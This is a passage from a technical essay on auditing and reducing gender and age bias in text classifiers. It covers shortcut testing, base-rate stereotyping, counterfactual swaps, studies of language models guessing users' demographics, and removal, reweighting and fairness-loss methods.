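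In Prost and colleagues' table, the four networks rank in the same order by how well a probe recovers gender as they do by gap. Shen and colleagues found no such pattern, probably because their methods also changed what the head learned from the representation, for instance by resampling the training data. Prost and colleagues kept the network and its loss the same and varied only how gender entered. Leakage can help explain a gap if everything else stays fixed, and shortcut testing is one way to keep it fixed.

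### Running the test on a text classifier

Before training anything, the company's engineers should choose the error rate to compare, here the false positive rate, and the lowest AUC they would accept. They then train classifiers with a gender head at 25 values of λ on both sides of zero, with five seeds each. They probe every frozen encoder for gender, using authors left out of its training data, and measure every classifier's gap in that error rate on the same test posts. Higher probe accuracy indicates that an encoder carries more information about gender, so if the classifiers use gender as a shortcut, probe accuracy and the gap would be positively correlated. A negative correlation would mean that classifiers whose encoders carry more information about gender are fairer, which would support adding the head.

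The engineers should record the gap with its sign, as women's rate minus men's. If the gap shifts steadily from +5 points at one end of the λ range to −5 at the other, its absolute size shrinks and then grows again, so the rank correlation between that size and encoding would be near zero even though gender strongly affects the results. They should also repeat the analysis for λ ≥ 0 alone. A correlation over the whole range can come from gradient reversal at negative λ, as it probably did with the original X-rays, and is then weak evidence of the gender head's effect.

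The test needs encoding to vary widely, and with text it may not. Elazar and Goldberg's results for gender on single tweets suggest that the company might be able to move its probe's accuracy only between about 58% and 68%. Brown and colleagues warn that the correlation is unreliable if λ doesn't cover most of the range between the two bounds. In their simulations, encoding could also vary a lot with the random seed alone, so the engineers should first check that λ changes it consistently.

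Noise in the gap is the other difficulty. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, reports that on a set of toxic comments, fairness scores varied more during training than performance did. Suppose that as the encoding weakens across its range, the true gap falls evenly from 8 points to 4, while random seeds add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Four points spread evenly have a standard deviation of 4/√12 = 1.15, so the expected correlation is

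1.15 / √(1.15² + 5²) = 0.22

The engineers would have about a 70% chance of getting a significant result with 125 classifiers, but only about a 20% chance with 25. So a company that trained only 25 would probably miss a shortcut that accounts for half of its gap. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the engineers should fit a line to see how many points the gap changes for each point of probe accuracy.

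If each run takes 15 minutes on one graphics processor, training 125 classifiers would take about 31 hours, and training the probes would add little time. For most companies, the gender labels will cost more than the computing. The engineers need labels for the training posts and for a test set large enough to measure the gap reliably. They also need a validation set if they want to deploy one of the fairer classifiers that the test happens to produce.

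Brown and colleagues' check with altered data is worth copying. The company's training posts already link gender to offensiveness, since men's posts are offensive three times as often as women's. The engineers can strengthen that link by dropping some of men's harmless posts and some of women's offensive ones, then run the whole test again. If the test finds no shortcut even in the altered data, it isn't sensitive enough, and a null result on the real data is little evidence against a shortcut.

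### What the test can miss

Shortcut testing tracks how much gender information the encoder carries on average, so it can miss rare but strong cues. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) linked actors' names to positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier relied on it almost completely and misclassified every test review whose sentiment was the opposite of the one linked to the name. If 1% of the company's posts contained a phrase like "as a mum of three" and the other posts revealed nothing about gender, even a perfect probe would be right only 50.5% of the time. The classifier could misjudge every one of those mothers while the probe's accuracy stayed near chance and the overall gap stayed small.

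Lowering λ can also remove information other than gender. Gradient reversal makes the encoder lose information that helps predict gender, which may include slang or topics that the main task needs. If the gap shrinks, it might be because the encoder lost those features. The test also can't reveal a gap that biased labels hide. Brown and colleagues tested only one attribute at a time. They think the method could extend to combinations such as older women, but that the networks might be harder to train.

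Finding a shortcut doesn't rule out other causes of unfairness. Even on the data in which Brown and colleagues had linked age to effusion, gradient reversal removed only about half of the unfairness. Balancing the training data worked better and didn't reduce performance.

### Current tools

Software for this kind of audit mostly looks for encoding. The most comprehensive recent package is Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues' *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which offers more than 20 ways of detecting shortcuts in stored embeddings, including probes, clustering and comparisons of error rates. It counts a shortcut as present if the embeddings still reveal the attribute after accounting for the true label. By that definition, the acne network probably has one. Cajas and colleagues note that detecting a shortcut doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies on the attribute or that anyone is harmed.

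In a benchmark of 13 of the methods, three always raised an alarm, even on artificial data with no shortcut, and the paper recommends leaving them out. On one collection of chest X-rays, between 6 and 8 of the 13 methods detected patients' sex, depending on the encoder, or between 3 and 5 of 10 without the three unreliable ones. The package's probe flagged sex for six of the seven encoders and race for none, while a clustering method flagged both for all seven.

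Cajas and colleagues also tried counting a shortcut only if at least 7 of 12 methods agreed. This rule gave no false alarms on the artificial data, but it missed weak shortcuts. For the weakest shortcuts they planted, five methods raised an alarm, including the three that always do.

The package has not been validated on text, and some of its methods get worse as the vectors get longer. One raised false alarms on all the shortcut-free data once the vectors had 256 numbers or more, and another did so at 512, the longest length that Cajas and colleagues tried. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers. A company that wants to use the package should first shuffle the gender labels among the authors in its data, run every method on the shuffled data several times, and drop any that keeps finding a shortcut.

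## Checking whether the model treats people as group averages

A classifier can have the same error rates for men and women and still misjudge the men and women who are unlike most of their group. Shortcut testing compares averages over whole groups, so it can't detect this. The company also needs to check for stereotyping, which means basing a prediction about someone on their group's average when the evidence about that person supports a different prediction. A model can learn to do this from correct labels, without anyone intending it.

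### When the group outweighs the person

Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset have the label "depressed". Someone writes a text that is 1.2 times as likely to come from a depressed person as from anyone else. To combine the two facts, a model can turn the base rate into odds, multiply by 1.2, and turn the result back into a probability:

woman: 0.6 / 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.8, and 1.8 / 2.8 = 64%

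man: 0.4 / 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.8, and 0.8 / 1.8 = 44%

At a threshold of 50%, the model flags the woman and misses the man, although they wrote the same words. With equal numbers of men and women, a model with no information about gender would start from 50% and give both of them 55%.

The model can miss the man even when his text gives stronger evidence of depression than a flagged woman's. If a depressed person were 1.4 times as likely as a non-depressed person to write his text, he would get 48%, still below the threshold. A woman whose text had a ratio of only 0.7, which is evidence against depression, would get 51% and be flagged.

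The threshold also exaggerates the difference between the groups. If the texts contained no evidence, the model would give every woman 60% and every man 40%, so it would flag all of the women and none of the men. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found a milder exaggeration in models that label images. Cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men in the training images, and 68% more likely in the trained model's predictions.

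### "But the scores are accurate on average"

A defender of the model could reply that 64% and 44% are correct. Take 100 women and 100 men who all wrote texts like this one. A model without gender flags all 200 and makes 92 mistakes, because 36 of the women and 56 of the men aren't depressed. The model with gender flags only the women and makes 80 mistakes: it wrongly flags the same 36 women and misses 44 depressed men.

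That is a gain if a missed case is no worse than a false alarm, but in screening a missed case is usually worse. If it is twice as bad, the model with gender scores 36 + 2 × 44 = 124 against 92, where lower is better. The right threshold would then be one third, and the man's 44% would be enough to flag him. So some of the harm in the example comes from a badly chosen threshold, though even with the right one a man would need stronger evidence than a woman to be flagged.

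The reply also depends on the labels being right. If 60% of the men were depressed too, but a third of those men never got a diagnosis, only 40% of the men would have the label. The man's true probability would be 64%, but a model trained on these labels would give him about 43%. Test data with the same labels would hide the error, as with biased annotations.

Accuracy on average doesn't show that a model has learned anything about individuals. A model that predicted 60% for every woman and 40% for every man, whatever they wrote, would be perfectly accurate on average if those were the true rates for each group.

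A text classifier also has to guess the author's gender. Imagine a woman whose style makes the model 90% sure that she is a man. The model starts from a weighted average of the base rates for men (40%) and women (60%), which is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%. The same text raises this to 46%, so the model misses her. If it had started from the base rate for women, it would have reached 64%. Even someone who accepts the argument from base rates has to admit that the model used the wrong one for her.

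### What a gender or age head learns about people

A demographic head lowers its loss by using anything that separates the groups in its training data. Suppose women wrote 70% of the posts about furniture, and nothing else in those posts reveals the author's gender. The head does best by predicting a 70% chance that the author is a woman for every one of these posts, including the 30% written by men. This lowers its average loss from 0.69 to 0.61, so the encoder learns to treat furniture as a sign that the author is a woman. If women in the data also have the label "depressed" more often, the main head can use this feature to raise the depression score of anyone who writes about furniture.

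Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, found that topics had this effect. They trained classifiers to predict gender and age from two collections of English texts, one of online conversations and one of blogs from 2004, whose writers had reported their own gender and age. In the conversations, the classifier more often mistook men for women when they wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, and women for men when they wrote about games. Love and religion were among the most common topics for people in their twenties, and furniture and weight for people in their thirties.

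These cues don't carry over well from one kind of writing to another. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same collection as the test data and when they trained it on the other collection.

| | Gender, same collection | Gender, other collection | Age, same collection | Age, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on conversations | 64% | 55% | 65% | 37% |
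| Tested on blogs | 79% | 69% | 76% | 38% |

Chance is 50% for gender. Always guessing the largest age group in the cross-collection test would have scored 33% on conversations and 42% on blogs, so the age classifiers had learned almost nothing that transferred. Even grammatical differences were inconsistent, with women using more adjectives than men in the English conversations but fewer in a matching set of Spanish ones. If the company trained an age head on posts from a gardening forum, the encoder might mainly learn which age groups garden.

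Chen and colleagues trained these classifiers to predict gender and age without a main task. But a demographic head on a shared encoder learns to make the same predictions from the same kind of data, so it will probably pick up the same topics.

A few age categories can leave out many people. The blog data used three bands, 13 to 17, 23 to 27 and 33 to 47, so it contained nobody aged 20 or 60. An age head trained on these bands would still assign a 60-year-old to one of them.

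Binary gender labels hide variation of a different kind. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, studied 14,464 American Twitter users, whose gender they inferred from first names. A classifier that counted words got gender right for 88% of them. They then ignored gender and grouped the users by vocabulary. Most of the resulting clusters leaned clearly towards men or women, but some contradicted the average for their own gender:

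- Women used more words like "nah" and "haha", which aren't in the dictionary, than men did (3.55 against 3.35 per 100 words). In the cluster with the largest share of women, 90%, the rate was only 1.93.
- Men swore more than women. Four of the mostly male clusters swore less than women overall.
- One mostly male cluster, whose vocabulary had features of AAE, used 11.2 non-dictionary words per 100, by far the most of any cluster.

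A gender head that treated informal spelling as a sign that the writer was a woman would therefore do worst on that last cluster, and its error rates would differ by dialect as well as by gender.

About 1,050 women (roughly one in six) were in mostly male clusters, and about 1,240 men (roughly one in five) were in mostly female ones. Bamman and colleagues argue that these people aren't statistical noise. The women whose language the classifier rated least typical of women also had networks that were only 40% female on average, compared with 58% for all women and 77% for the most typical. A gender head is therefore more likely to misclassify people who differ from the average in other ways too, and they may get the wrong treatment every time they post.

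A model can treat people as group averages even when the developer uses the group attribute only in training. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, so the men, who averaged 11 years against the women's 5, got more of the jobs. The women also had longer hair on average. A method that used gender in training but not as an input equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old rule would have hired, and helped some long-haired men.

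Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science, after changing a quarter of the women's "admit" labels to "reject" to imitate discrimination. The other data in the applications barely revealed gender (an AUC of 0.59), but the fairness method still changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women, whose applications all looked like a man's. The method they studied tries to equalise outcomes, which a plain gender head doesn't, so the direction of the harm could differ. But in both cases the finished model has only proxies for gender, and the proxies are wrong for atypical people.

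### Testing people who are unlike their group

The most direct test is to measure error rates separately for these people. The engineers train a simple gender classifier on authors outside the test set, then apply it to each test author's posts, leaving out the ones being tested. They then split test authors of each gender by whether the classifier guessed their gender correctly.

In the company's earlier test, the moderation classifier wrongly flagged 35 of the 700 inoffensive posts by men, or 5%. Suppose the men's posts split like this (the figures are again invented):

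| Inoffensive posts by men whose writing... | Posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles other men's | 560 | 14 | 2.5% |
| Resembles women's | 140 | 21 | 15.0% |

The men's average of 5% is not accurate for either group. The 12.5-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but stereotyping may not be the cause. Men whose writing resembles women's may write about different subjects, and the classifier may perform poorly on those subjects whoever is writing. The engineers should therefore repeat the test on the λ = 0 model.

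The main obstacle is sample size. If a fifth of men are atypical, the company needs about five times as many posts by men to measure the error rate for atypical men as precisely as the rate for men overall.

### Swapping the cues and keeping the content

The engineers can also change the signs of gender in a post and see whether the score changes. For example, a moderation classifier should give "As a mum of three, I think this policy is rubbish" the same score when "mum" is changed to "dad". This test catches rare, strong cues that shortcut testing can miss. It only works on posts where gender doesn't affect the right answer, which rules out, for instance, screening a post about a recent birth for depression.

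The result can depend on which cue the engineers swap, as Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) show in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three language models, Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone such as an employer or landlord was breaking the law. They chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race and gender through a first name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, and for race they also rewrote the question in African American English (AAE).

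In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two signals of gender led to significantly opposite results about which gender got the better outcome. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached the opposite conclusion from most of the other signals in 22.6% of cases for gender and 32.4% for race. The results for first names never contradicted the majority on gender, but names aren't necessarily the correct measure, because a model could treat names fairly and still react to something else.

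Part of the explanation is that each signal also changes other things. For example, an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and harder to read, and reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. The model's inference about the user also mattered more than the identity the signal was meant to convey. GPT-5.2 suggested a salary about $1,240 higher when it had classed the user as Black rather than White, and the intended race made no significant difference beyond that. This supports sorting test authors by how their writing reads as well as by their actual gender.

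The company's engineers should swap names, family roles and statements such as "I'm a woman", not just "mum" for "dad", and report the results for each kind of swap separately. None of these swaps changes the writer's style, which is what a gender head mostly learns from. A language model could rewrite posts in another style, but it might change how offensive they are, so moderators would have to check the results.

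### Comparing identical content

The strictest check compares the model's scores for identical content from different people. A classifier that receives only the post always passes, because identical text gets an identical score. The man and woman in the base-rate example could get different scores only if the model also received information that indicated their gender, such as a profile field or their other posts.

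Testing with identical words is therefore useful only for a model that has such a source. Speech is the clearest case, since a voice reveals age and gender whatever the person says. For a text classifier, the closest equivalent is a set of posts that moderators consider equally offensive, written by men and women with recognisably different styles. The engineers can compare the average scores for men and women within each set. Any difference needs further checking, because two posts that moderators rate the same may not be equally clear.

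### Subtracting the effect of gender

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to remove the group's influence while keeping the individual's evidence. It uses audio recordings of clinical interviews, not text. In the training data, 24 of 63 women (38.1%) and 19 of 79 men (24.1%) were depressed.

Their model makes one prediction from gender and voice together and another from gender with the voice replaced by a learned constant, then subtracts the second from the first. The base-rate example shows why this should work. On a logarithmic scale of odds, being a woman adds 0.41, being a man subtracts 0.41, and the text adds 0.18 for both. Subtracting the part due to gender leaves 0.18 in each case, which is a probability of 55%. The actual method separates out gender less exactly, because it passes the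 sums through a nonlinear function and the network that analyses the voice also receives gender.

They tested the method on two networks with 24 women and 23 men, seven of each depressed. The scores they report imply these counts:

| | Women flagged | Depressed women caught | Men flagged | Depressed men caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, ordinary | 11 | 5 of 7 | 4 | 2 of 7 |
| Network A, gender subtracted | 6 | 3 of 7 | 8 | 4 of 7 |
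| Network B, ordinary | 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Network B, gender subtracted | 7 | 5 of 7 | 9 | 6 of 7 |

Network A originally flagged women 2.6 times as often as men. Afterwards it flagged them 0.72 times as often, so the method overcorrected. Its F1 score rose from 0.582 to 0.654 for men and fell slightly, from 0.644 to 0.631, for women. It identified seven of the 14 depressed people both before and after, but the second seven included two more men and two fewer women. Network B's F1 score rose for both groups, from 0.775 to 0.808 for men and from 0.772 to 0.798 for women.

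Hu and colleagues conclude that their method improves both fairness and accuracy. The fairness measures improved a lot, but each network correctly classified only one more person out of 47. The test data also suited the method, because the men and women in them had almost the same rate of depression. In a clinic where women were depressed more often than men, subtracting the effect of gender could reduce accuracy.

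Both networks received gender as an input, so the experiment provides little evidence about using gender as an auxiliary target. To copy the method, a company with a text classifier would need to know every writer's gender or rely on the guess from its model's gender-prediction head. That guess would be wrong for the atypical writers whom the correction is supposed to protect.

### Language models that guess who the user is

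Large language models stereotype users even without being trained to predict gender or age through a dedicated head. The studies below show how a network that has learned group differences responds to a hint about someone's group, though they don't test auxiliary targets.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 language models 212 everyday questions without demographic clues and instructed them to infer the asker's gender, race, income level, location and education. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 gave an answer almost every time, while GPT-5 nearly always declined. Most models defaulted to a white, educated man from a city. When they guessed "woman", their explanations mentioned care, empathy or planning ahead, as they did for a question about preparing for a cruise.

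Because the models were instructed to guess, these rates are a poor measure of what they do unprompted, so Panda and colleagues also looked at ordinary answers. For three models, the answer to the plain question was slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed than to the answer for the other gender. On questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the answer for men and 0.96 from the answer for women. They interpret this as silent personalization. But the topic could explain both the guess and the similarity, since a question about childcare may get much the same answer whether or not the model assumes the user is a mother. Telling the models to abstain when they had no evidence removed nearly all the guesses about gender and race.

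Topic also misled the models in *ParlAI Vote* (2025) when they guessed the gender of Members of the European Parliament. In the errors linked to the word "economic", the models mistook women for men 145 times and men for women 31 times. A general tendency to guess "man" probably accounts for some of the difference.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested the argument from average accuracy on seven language models. They gave each model the demographic profiles of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, an international poll, and had it predict their answers to 55 questions. For five of the seven models, the profiles improved the match with people's real answers by 0.03 to 0.27 on a correlation scale. The profiles also pulled the predictions towards the group's typical answers. For 83.2% of people, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions were closer to their group's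 centre than their own answers were. When another group member's answers replaced the predictions, the figure was about 50%.

A model that knows only someone's age, education and similar details would score 100% on this measure if it always predicted the group's typical answer, which is the best prediction available. By the definition used here, that isn't yet stereotyping, because the model has no individual evidence to ignore. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to excuse, because the profile made its predictions less accurate and still pulled 69.4% of people towards the centre.

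Zhong and colleagues then replaced the profiles with conversations, and the pull weakened in all seven models, from 80.8% to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. They take this to mean that conversations preserve individuality. However, a language model had written the conversations from the same profiles, so they contained little real information about the person, and most models also predicted less accurately from them. With 80 real conversations, predictions from three of the four models tested moved away from the group's centre, but this doesn't show whether they moved closer to the person.

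*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight speech models that recognise a speaker's group also stereotype its members. The models heard synthetic voices of different ages and genders, then chose between a stereotyped continuation and one that went against the stereotype. A balanced model would choose each 50% of the time. Qwen3-Omni recognised elderly speakers 88.1% of the time but chose the stereotyped continuation for them only 53.1% of the time. When the prompt also stated the speaker's age, the rate of stereotyped choices rose to 85.3%. Across the eight models, stating the age raised this rate by 20.1 points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones, while stating the gender raised it by 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men.

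They also measured personalization, which they consider appropriate only when the user asks for it, for example by requesting product recommendations that fit the speaker. The models that personalized more by gender also tended to stereotype more, and stating the attribute increased both. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. Eight models are too few to establish a general rule. Much of the stereotyping also appeared when the models saw only a transcript, so it probably came from the underlying language model.

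Qwen3-Omni's results fit the earlier finding that a network can encode an attribute without using it. They also suggest a risk for the company, because a head that predicts gender or age makes the attribute easier for the rest of the network to use. Adding the head might therefore affect the model more like stating someone's age than like leaving it implicit in their voice. To test this, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the head and compare how often each chooses the stereotype.

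## Other ways to use the same labels: removal, reweighting and fairness losses

A company that has gender labels can use them in other ways besides training its encoder to predict gender. It could hide gender from the classifier, reweight its training posts, or penalise unequal error rates. It could also keep the gender head and use its predictions to adjust the final decision. Researchers have tested most of these options more thoroughly than training on gender prediction as an auxiliary task.

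### What hiding the attribute guarantees

If the representation contains nothing about gender, the offensiveness head can't use gender. Parikh and colleagues distinguish two ways to hide it.

The stricter approach is full independence, meaning that the representations of men's and women's posts have the same distribution. The head's only input is the representation, so it must then flag equal shares of men's and women's posts (demographic parity), as Elazar and Goldberg also showed.

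The other way is to require independence within each outcome, so that men's and women's offensive posts have the same distribution, and so do their inoffensive posts. By the same reasoning, the head then catches equal shares of men's and women's offensive posts and wrongly flags equal shares of their inoffensive ones, a condition called equalized odds.

When base rates differ, the company can't have both. If π is the share of a group's posts that are offensive, the group's flag rate is

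flag rate = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With rates of 80% and 5% for everyone, the company's classifier would flag 27.5% of men's posts and 12.5% of women's. Two groups with different values of π can have the same TPR, FPR and flag rate only if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier like that flags harmless posts as often as offensive ones.

Full independence therefore forces errors. Let q be the flag rate that both groups share. In each group, q exceeds π by the wrong flags minus the misses, counted as shares of all the group's posts. The error rate e is the wrong flags plus the misses, so it is at least |q − π|. Adding the two groups gives

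e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |π₁ − q| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

For the company, that minimum is 20 points, and the choice of q affects how the errors are split between men and women. At q = 10%, the classifier would miss at least 200 of the men's 300 offensive posts but could make no errors on the women's posts. At q = 30%, it would wrongly flag at least 200 of the women's 900 harmless posts but could make no errors on the men's.

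The same arithmetic shows why some leakage is harmless. If an encoder captured only whether a post is offensive, and did so without error, guessing "man" for every offensive post and "woman" for the rest would be right for 1,200 of the 2,000 test posts, or 60%. The company could lower this to 50% only by making the encoder worse at detecting offensive posts.

### What happened when researchers removed it

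Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, but not on text. To widen the difference in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The table shows their results for two census datasets, averaged over three seeds. The gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well a probe could still recover the group.

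| | AUC on the main task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary training | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Adult, full independence | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Adult, independence within outcomes | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Dutch, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Dutch, full independence | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
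| Dutch, independence within outcomes | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

On the Dutch data, ordinary training almost satisfied equalized odds. Full independence raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. The difference between groups in the share of positive predictions that were correct also grew, from 0.27 to 0.63. The deleted cases don't explain the damage, because full independence still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.27 on the unaltered Dutch data.

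Independence within outcomes worked much better. It narrowed the equalized-odds gap in six of the seven tasks and never lowered AUC by more than 0.03. The exception was a dataset on crime in American communities, where one group had fewer than 80 rows for at least one outcome.

The same results also offer some support for removing group information. Full independence narrowed the equalized-odds gap from 0.15 to 0.11 on COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, from 0.10 to 0.05 for fluid in the lungs, and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart. On the X-ray tasks, AUC fell by only 0.01. The ordinary X-ray networks encoded the group almost perfectly (a probe AUC of 0.98), far more strongly than differences in disease rates could require. If a network uses that extra information as a shortcut, weakening it should help. Removal was also incomplete, with probes still reaching an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64,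 so the networks may have kept the group information needed for diagnosis.

Parikh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. All their ordinary models had more encoding than accurate prediction required, and they recommend reducing it to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate. They also suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from removal because those studies' methods had not removed everything.

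Results on text are consistent with this. Han and colleagues tested adversarial heads, which the encoder learns to make fail, on the occupation biographies and on tweets labeled for sentiment. On the biographies, the gap in true positive rate fell from 16.0 to 12.7 points, while accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. On the tweets, the gap fell from 31.0 to 22.2 points and accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.3%. Elazar and Goldberg found that an attribute can remain in the encoder's representations even when the adversarial head predicts it no better than chance, but narrowing the gap may not require removing it completely.

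### Removal for one population and one task

A company's base rates change as its user base does. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data where the rates increasingly differed. Under full independence, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under independence within outcomes, the equalized-odds gap changed little, from 0.05 to 0.03. That method matches men's offensive posts with women's offensive posts, and changing the number of these posts doesn't change their content.

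*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the first result. No fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population unless the classifiers built on it give everyone the same answer.

They also proved that a representation can't guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and allow accurate predictions on both, unless the groups have equal base rates. Suppose the company wants one encoder to be fair for detecting offensiveness and spam, whatever classifier anyone builds on it. If the encoder is good enough for a perfect spam filter, someone could use that filter as an offensiveness classifier. The guarantee then requires the filter to flag equal shares of men's and women's offensive posts, and equal shares of their inoffensive ones. The same holds with the tasks swapped. These conditions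 can all hold only if men and women write offensive posts at the same rate and spam at the same rate. Otherwise, the company would have to hide gender separately for each task, using that task's labels.

### Balancing the training data

Reweighting leaves the encoder free to learn about gender and changes what it gains by doing so. Han and colleagues aim at equal true positive rates. If n is the number of training examples, n_T the number of positive ones, and L_T,0 and L_T,1 the average losses on the two groups' positive examples, their objective is

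L = (n_T / n) × ½ × (L_T,0 + L_T,1) + the usual loss on the negative examples

Ordinary training weights the two groups' losses by group size, so a model can do well overall by performing well on the larger group. This method weights the groups equally. The cross-entropy loss is linked to the true positive rate because the negative of a group's average loss on positive examples roughly estimates the logarithm of its true positive rate. With more than two classes, the method balances the groups within each class.

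The table shows the results on the biographies, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Examples | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 points |
| Equal totals for men and women overall, by weights | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Equal totals within each occupation, by weights | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal totals within each occupation, by dropping examples | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
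| Equal totals for every combination of occupation and gender, by weights | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Balancing the overall numbers of men and women had almost no effect, since the biographies already had similar numbers of both. The problem was the link between gender and occupation. For balancing gender within each occupation, dropping 86% of the data gave better accuracy and fairness than weighting all of it. This may be because weighting gives a few biographies in the rarest combinations, such as male dietitians, very large weights, and the classifier overfits to them.

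On the tweets, balancing reduced the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE and 80% of the sad ones were not, and the ordinary model probably relied on this artificial link. Balancing did about as well as adversarial training on the tweets, but it took 0.8 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 36 times for the adversarial method.

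The gap had grown to 65.2 points in the model that receives dialect as an input. Han and colleagues reduced it to 7.1 points, with an accuracy of 73.5%, by passing each tweet partly through the encoder meant for the other dialect and tuning the mixture on validation data. The best mixture sent one dialect's tweets almost entirely through the other dialect's encoder.

Balancing corrects an imbalance in the training data, regardless of which group the classifier treats worse. If the company's training posts resemble its test posts, balancing both classes would give men and women the same weighted share of offensive posts, 20%, instead of 30% for men and 10% for women. The classifier would then have less reason to score men's posts higher and women's lower, which would protect men from the base-rate shortcut. But the company's classifier wrongly flags women's harmless posts twice as often as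 men's, and raising women's scores would probably widen that gap. The engineers should find the cause of a gap before balancing the data.

### Penalising unequal error rates

A fairness loss targets the gap directly. The main idea of Aguirre and Dredze was to calculate their penalty on ε, the log ratio between groups' rates, from a task that has demographic labels and let the shared encoder carry the benefit to a task that has none. For a target task A and a second task B, the loss is

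L = L_A + L_B + λ max(0, ε_B − ε_t)

The tolerated inequality ε_t is zero. Nothing in the formula measures fairness on task A.

A group's true positive rate is noisy when computed from a single batch. If a batch of 32 posts contains only three offensive posts by women, for example, the model's true positive rate for women can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Aguirre and Dredze therefore keep running counts for each group. After each batch, they replace the old count N with (1 − ρ)N + ρ × (the count in the batch), so a small ρ smooths out the noise.

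The table shows three of the six tasks. HateXplain is a collection of hate speech labeled with the race each post attacks, and the reviews are grouped by combinations of gender and age (under 35 or over 45). A lower ε is fairer.

| | HateXplain: F1 | HateXplain: ε | Review sentiment: F1 | Review sentiment: ε | Review topic: F1 | Review topic: ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no penalty | 71.3 | 1.58 | 84.5 | 0.95 | 91.9 | 1.42 |
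| One task, penalty on that task | 71.5 | 1.63 | 85.6 | 0.77 | 92.1 | 1.04 |
| Two tasks, no penalty | 69.9 | 1.45 | 84.4 | 0.89 | 91.6 | 1.52 |
| Two tasks, penalty on the other task | 70.4 | 0.80 | 83.6 | 0.65 | 91.2 | 0.86 |

On HateXplain, the largest ratio between two groups' rates fell from 4.9 (e^1.58) to 2.2 (e^0.80), and F1 fell by less than a point. Adding a second task without a penalty lowered ε in four of the six tasks and raised it in two. With a penalty on the second task, ε was lower than the ordinary single-task model's in all six.

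Aguirre and Dredze also combined two partial sets of labels, penalising gender gaps on one review task and age gaps on the other. The value of ε, measured over combinations of gender and age, fell to 0.58 for sentiment and 0.82 for topic, the lowest for each task. A company that knows the gender of some users and the age of others could try this.

These results are less reliable than they look because ε reflects only the most extreme ratio and at least one group is very small. The HateXplain test set has 681 posts, of which about 35 target Hispanic people. If a fifth of those are harmless, as in the whole set, that group's false positive rate depends on seven posts.

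The second problem is how Aguirre and Dredze chose their models. From each set trained without a penalty, they took the model with the best F1 on validation data. From each set trained with a penalty, they took the model with the lowest ε on the target task among those with an F1 at least 95% of the baseline's. Some of the improvement could therefore come from selecting models for fairness, which Kulkarni and colleagues found can matter more than the training method.

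An appendix supports this suspicion. On four tasks, Aguirre and Dredze repeated the selection as if they had no demographic labels for the target task, choosing models by ε on the second task instead. These models were less fair on all four tasks than the ones chosen with target-task labels. They were also less fair than the ordinary single-task model on two tasks and the plain two-task model on three. A company using the method would therefore still need demographic labels for its validation posts, though not for its training posts.

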